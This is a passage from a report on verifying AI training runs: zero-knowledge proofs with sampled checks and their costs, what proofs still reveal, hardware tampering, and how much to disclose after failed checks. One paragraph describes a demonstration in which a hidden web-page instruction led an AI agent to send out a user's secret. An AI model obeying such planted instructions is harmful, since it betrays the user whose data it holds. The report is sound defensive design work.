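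Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can reduce this by about five orders of magnitude by checking samples instead of everything. Their method works as follows:

1. During training, the prover publishes hashes of the main results in every layer at every step.
2. The verifier picks a step, a calculation and 4,605 random entries in its result.
3. The prover repeats the step on its own GPUs and gives the numbers to a proof program, which keeps them private.
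4. The program proves that the numbers match the published hashes and that each chosen entry follows from its inputs, down to the rounding.

If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10⁻²⁰. That chance rises to about 1% if 0.1% are wrong, and to 63% if 0.01% are wrong. Finding no errors is therefore strong evidence against changes that affect many entries, but much weaker evidence against changes that affect only a few.

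The table gives their estimates for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion weights.

| What the proof covers | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| Six layers in a row | 11 minutes | $360 |
| A full training step | 7 hours | $14,000 |

A mixture of 10,610 such checks would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. Making the training exactly repeatable would cost more, between 1.6% and 8.2% in tests by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues on a small cluster. They expect a working prototype within about 36 months, which they argue is faster than waiting for special verification chips. They think those chips would take six to ten years and tie an agreement to a few manufacturers.

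Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that the proof costs are calculations and that the proving speed behind them may be optimistic. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward half of training, which calculates the corrections to the model's weights, for a full language model in the number formats GPUs use. They call producing one the riskiest step in their plan, because a basic obstacle would force them to redesign the plan. The plan doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, which many leading developers use.

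### What proofs still reveal

Standard proofs reveal the architecture. Cankaya describes work by Guo and colleagues that hides the architecture of image networks and discloses only their approximate scale. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the architecture in a private file and say that an outsider could infer only the number of layers and the approximate size.

Their plan could reveal more through its cap on total computation. To enforce the cap, each proof carries a public counter of the operations so far, and the difference between the counts at two consecutive steps is the exact number of operations in a step. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, an increase of 4.2 × 10¹⁷ for a step of a million tokens means a model of 70 billion weights. The prover could avoid this by proving only that the total is below the cap, which their system also allows.

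Proofs also don't remove the verifier's hardware from the recording stage. In the stronger version of the plan, a device owned by the verifier reads and hashes the messages between servers during training. Those messages include gradients, which can reveal training text, so the prover would have to contain this device as carefully as the hash processor on the outside cables. The weaker version uses the prover's network cards with certified firmware, which again requires trusting a manufacturer.

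Proofs can show that a calculation was correct, or that a public classifier flagged less than a certain share of the data. They are harder to use when the screening program is secret, because the prover has to run it.

### Shared flaws and tampered parts

Cross-checking protects the prover only if the verifier can't make the other computers produce the same wrong answer. Suppose the verifier has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in the prover's computer and the same chance with the third party's. If the two chances are independent, it has a 1% chance of being able to exploit both computers. If the flaw is in a software library that both computers use, that chance is 10%.

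Real independence is hard to achieve because few companies make advanced AI chips. Cankaya's division into executor and instructor reduces the problem, because the three parties can use similar accelerators as long as their small comparing devices differ. There is little experimental evidence for the approach. Cankaya cites SAFER PATH, which compares the results of several untrusted processors. The design relies on physically different processors, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip. Aircraft and spacecraft have long compared the outputs of redundant computers, but mostly to catch accidental faults.

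An attacker could also tamper with a device before it reaches the room. The verifier's computer is already under suspicion, so the greater danger is a modified part in the prover's machine. FPGAs give some protection because someone at the factory doesn't know which circuit the buyer will load. Cankaya relies on guards and random inspections for the rest, and has not yet worked out how to secure each stage from manufacture to installation. He also warns that an attacker can practise on a replica in secret. But the attacker has to get past every layer at once on the real system, and being caught once could end the agreement.

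### How much to say about a failure

Releasing only a verdict protects secrets, but it makes it hard for an honest prover to explain a failed check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips silently produce a wrong result about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 10 million GPU-hours, so it would contain 100 to 1,000 such errors. Spread over 100,000 steps, they would affect 0.1% to 1% of steps. If every replay covers one step and must match exactly, an honest prover would fail 3 to 30 of 3,000 checks.

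The two sides would therefore need the investigative steps discussed earlier even if the prover were honest, but agreeing on them in advance is difficult. The prover wants to reveal as little as possible, while the verifier wants to look before the prover can prepare an excuse. Cankaya considers this partly a political question, but he distinguishes three ways a check can stop early, which could each have their own rules:

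- The prover can't produce the records, or they don't match their hashes. The prover has failed the check outright.
- The replay gives a different result. The prover may have declared false settings or false work, or the equipment may have malfunctioned.
- The computers disagree with each other. The fault may lie with the room.

Counting a pass, this makes four possible outcomes, so each check can leak at most two bits. That leak is small enough to accept in return for knowing where to look.

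The room could also report where a replay first went wrong. If the prover committed to hashes of intermediate results, the computers could compare them in order and release the position of the first mismatch. A segment of 2,000 steps and 100 layers has 200,000 positions, so the report carries about 18 bits and none of the intermediate values. An engineer could use the position to distinguish a hardware error, which would begin in one layer at one moment, from a wrong software version, which would cause a mismatch at the first step.

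A written explanation would be more useful but much riskier. In a demonstration by Shiina and colleagues, a hidden instruction on a web page tricked an AI agent into sending out a user's secret. A second AI system then read the conversation inside the protected area and reported the cause without repeating the secret. A similar investigator could work in a replay room, but a 200-token report can carry up to 3,400 bits, and the three clusters would have to produce exactly the same text. A choice from a list of 16 agreed explanations would carry four bits.

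Finally, the room could send the full details to the prover alone. The prover already knows its own secrets, so sending it the details would not leak them, but might reveal how the verifier's screening works. The verifier would depend on the prover's account of what went wrong. Zero-knowledge proofs have the same drawback, because a corrupted step has no valid proof and only the prover can see why.

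### Designs and channels

The table compares the designs by the paths through which a hostile verifier could learn something. Every design also needs a limit on the number of answers.

| Design | Physical signals | Hidden data in the output | Timing of the output | Deliberate faults | Revealed even if everything works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three computers that must agree | Full shielding needed | Blocked, unless the computers share a flaw or run a hostile program | Removed by the prover's transceivers | Possible, up to an agreed limit | The verdict, and after a violation the hashes concerned |
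| Hash-only tap | Shielding needed around the tap | Caught afterwards, or blocked if the prover holds each hash until it has checked it | Removed by the prover's re-timer | Possible if the tap can stop working | The amount of traffic, and very short texts |
| One shared cluster | Full shielding needed if the verifier supplies it | Limited to the length of the verdict | Removed if the prover controls the exit | Possible | The verdict |
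| Hardware that certifies itself | Few, if the chips stay in the prover's data center | Depends on the chip's maker and open review | Not covered by CORDE | Depends on the chip's maker | The certified claim |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Only from the recording device | None from the replay | Controlled by the prover | None from the replay | The architecture, or the number of layers and rough size |
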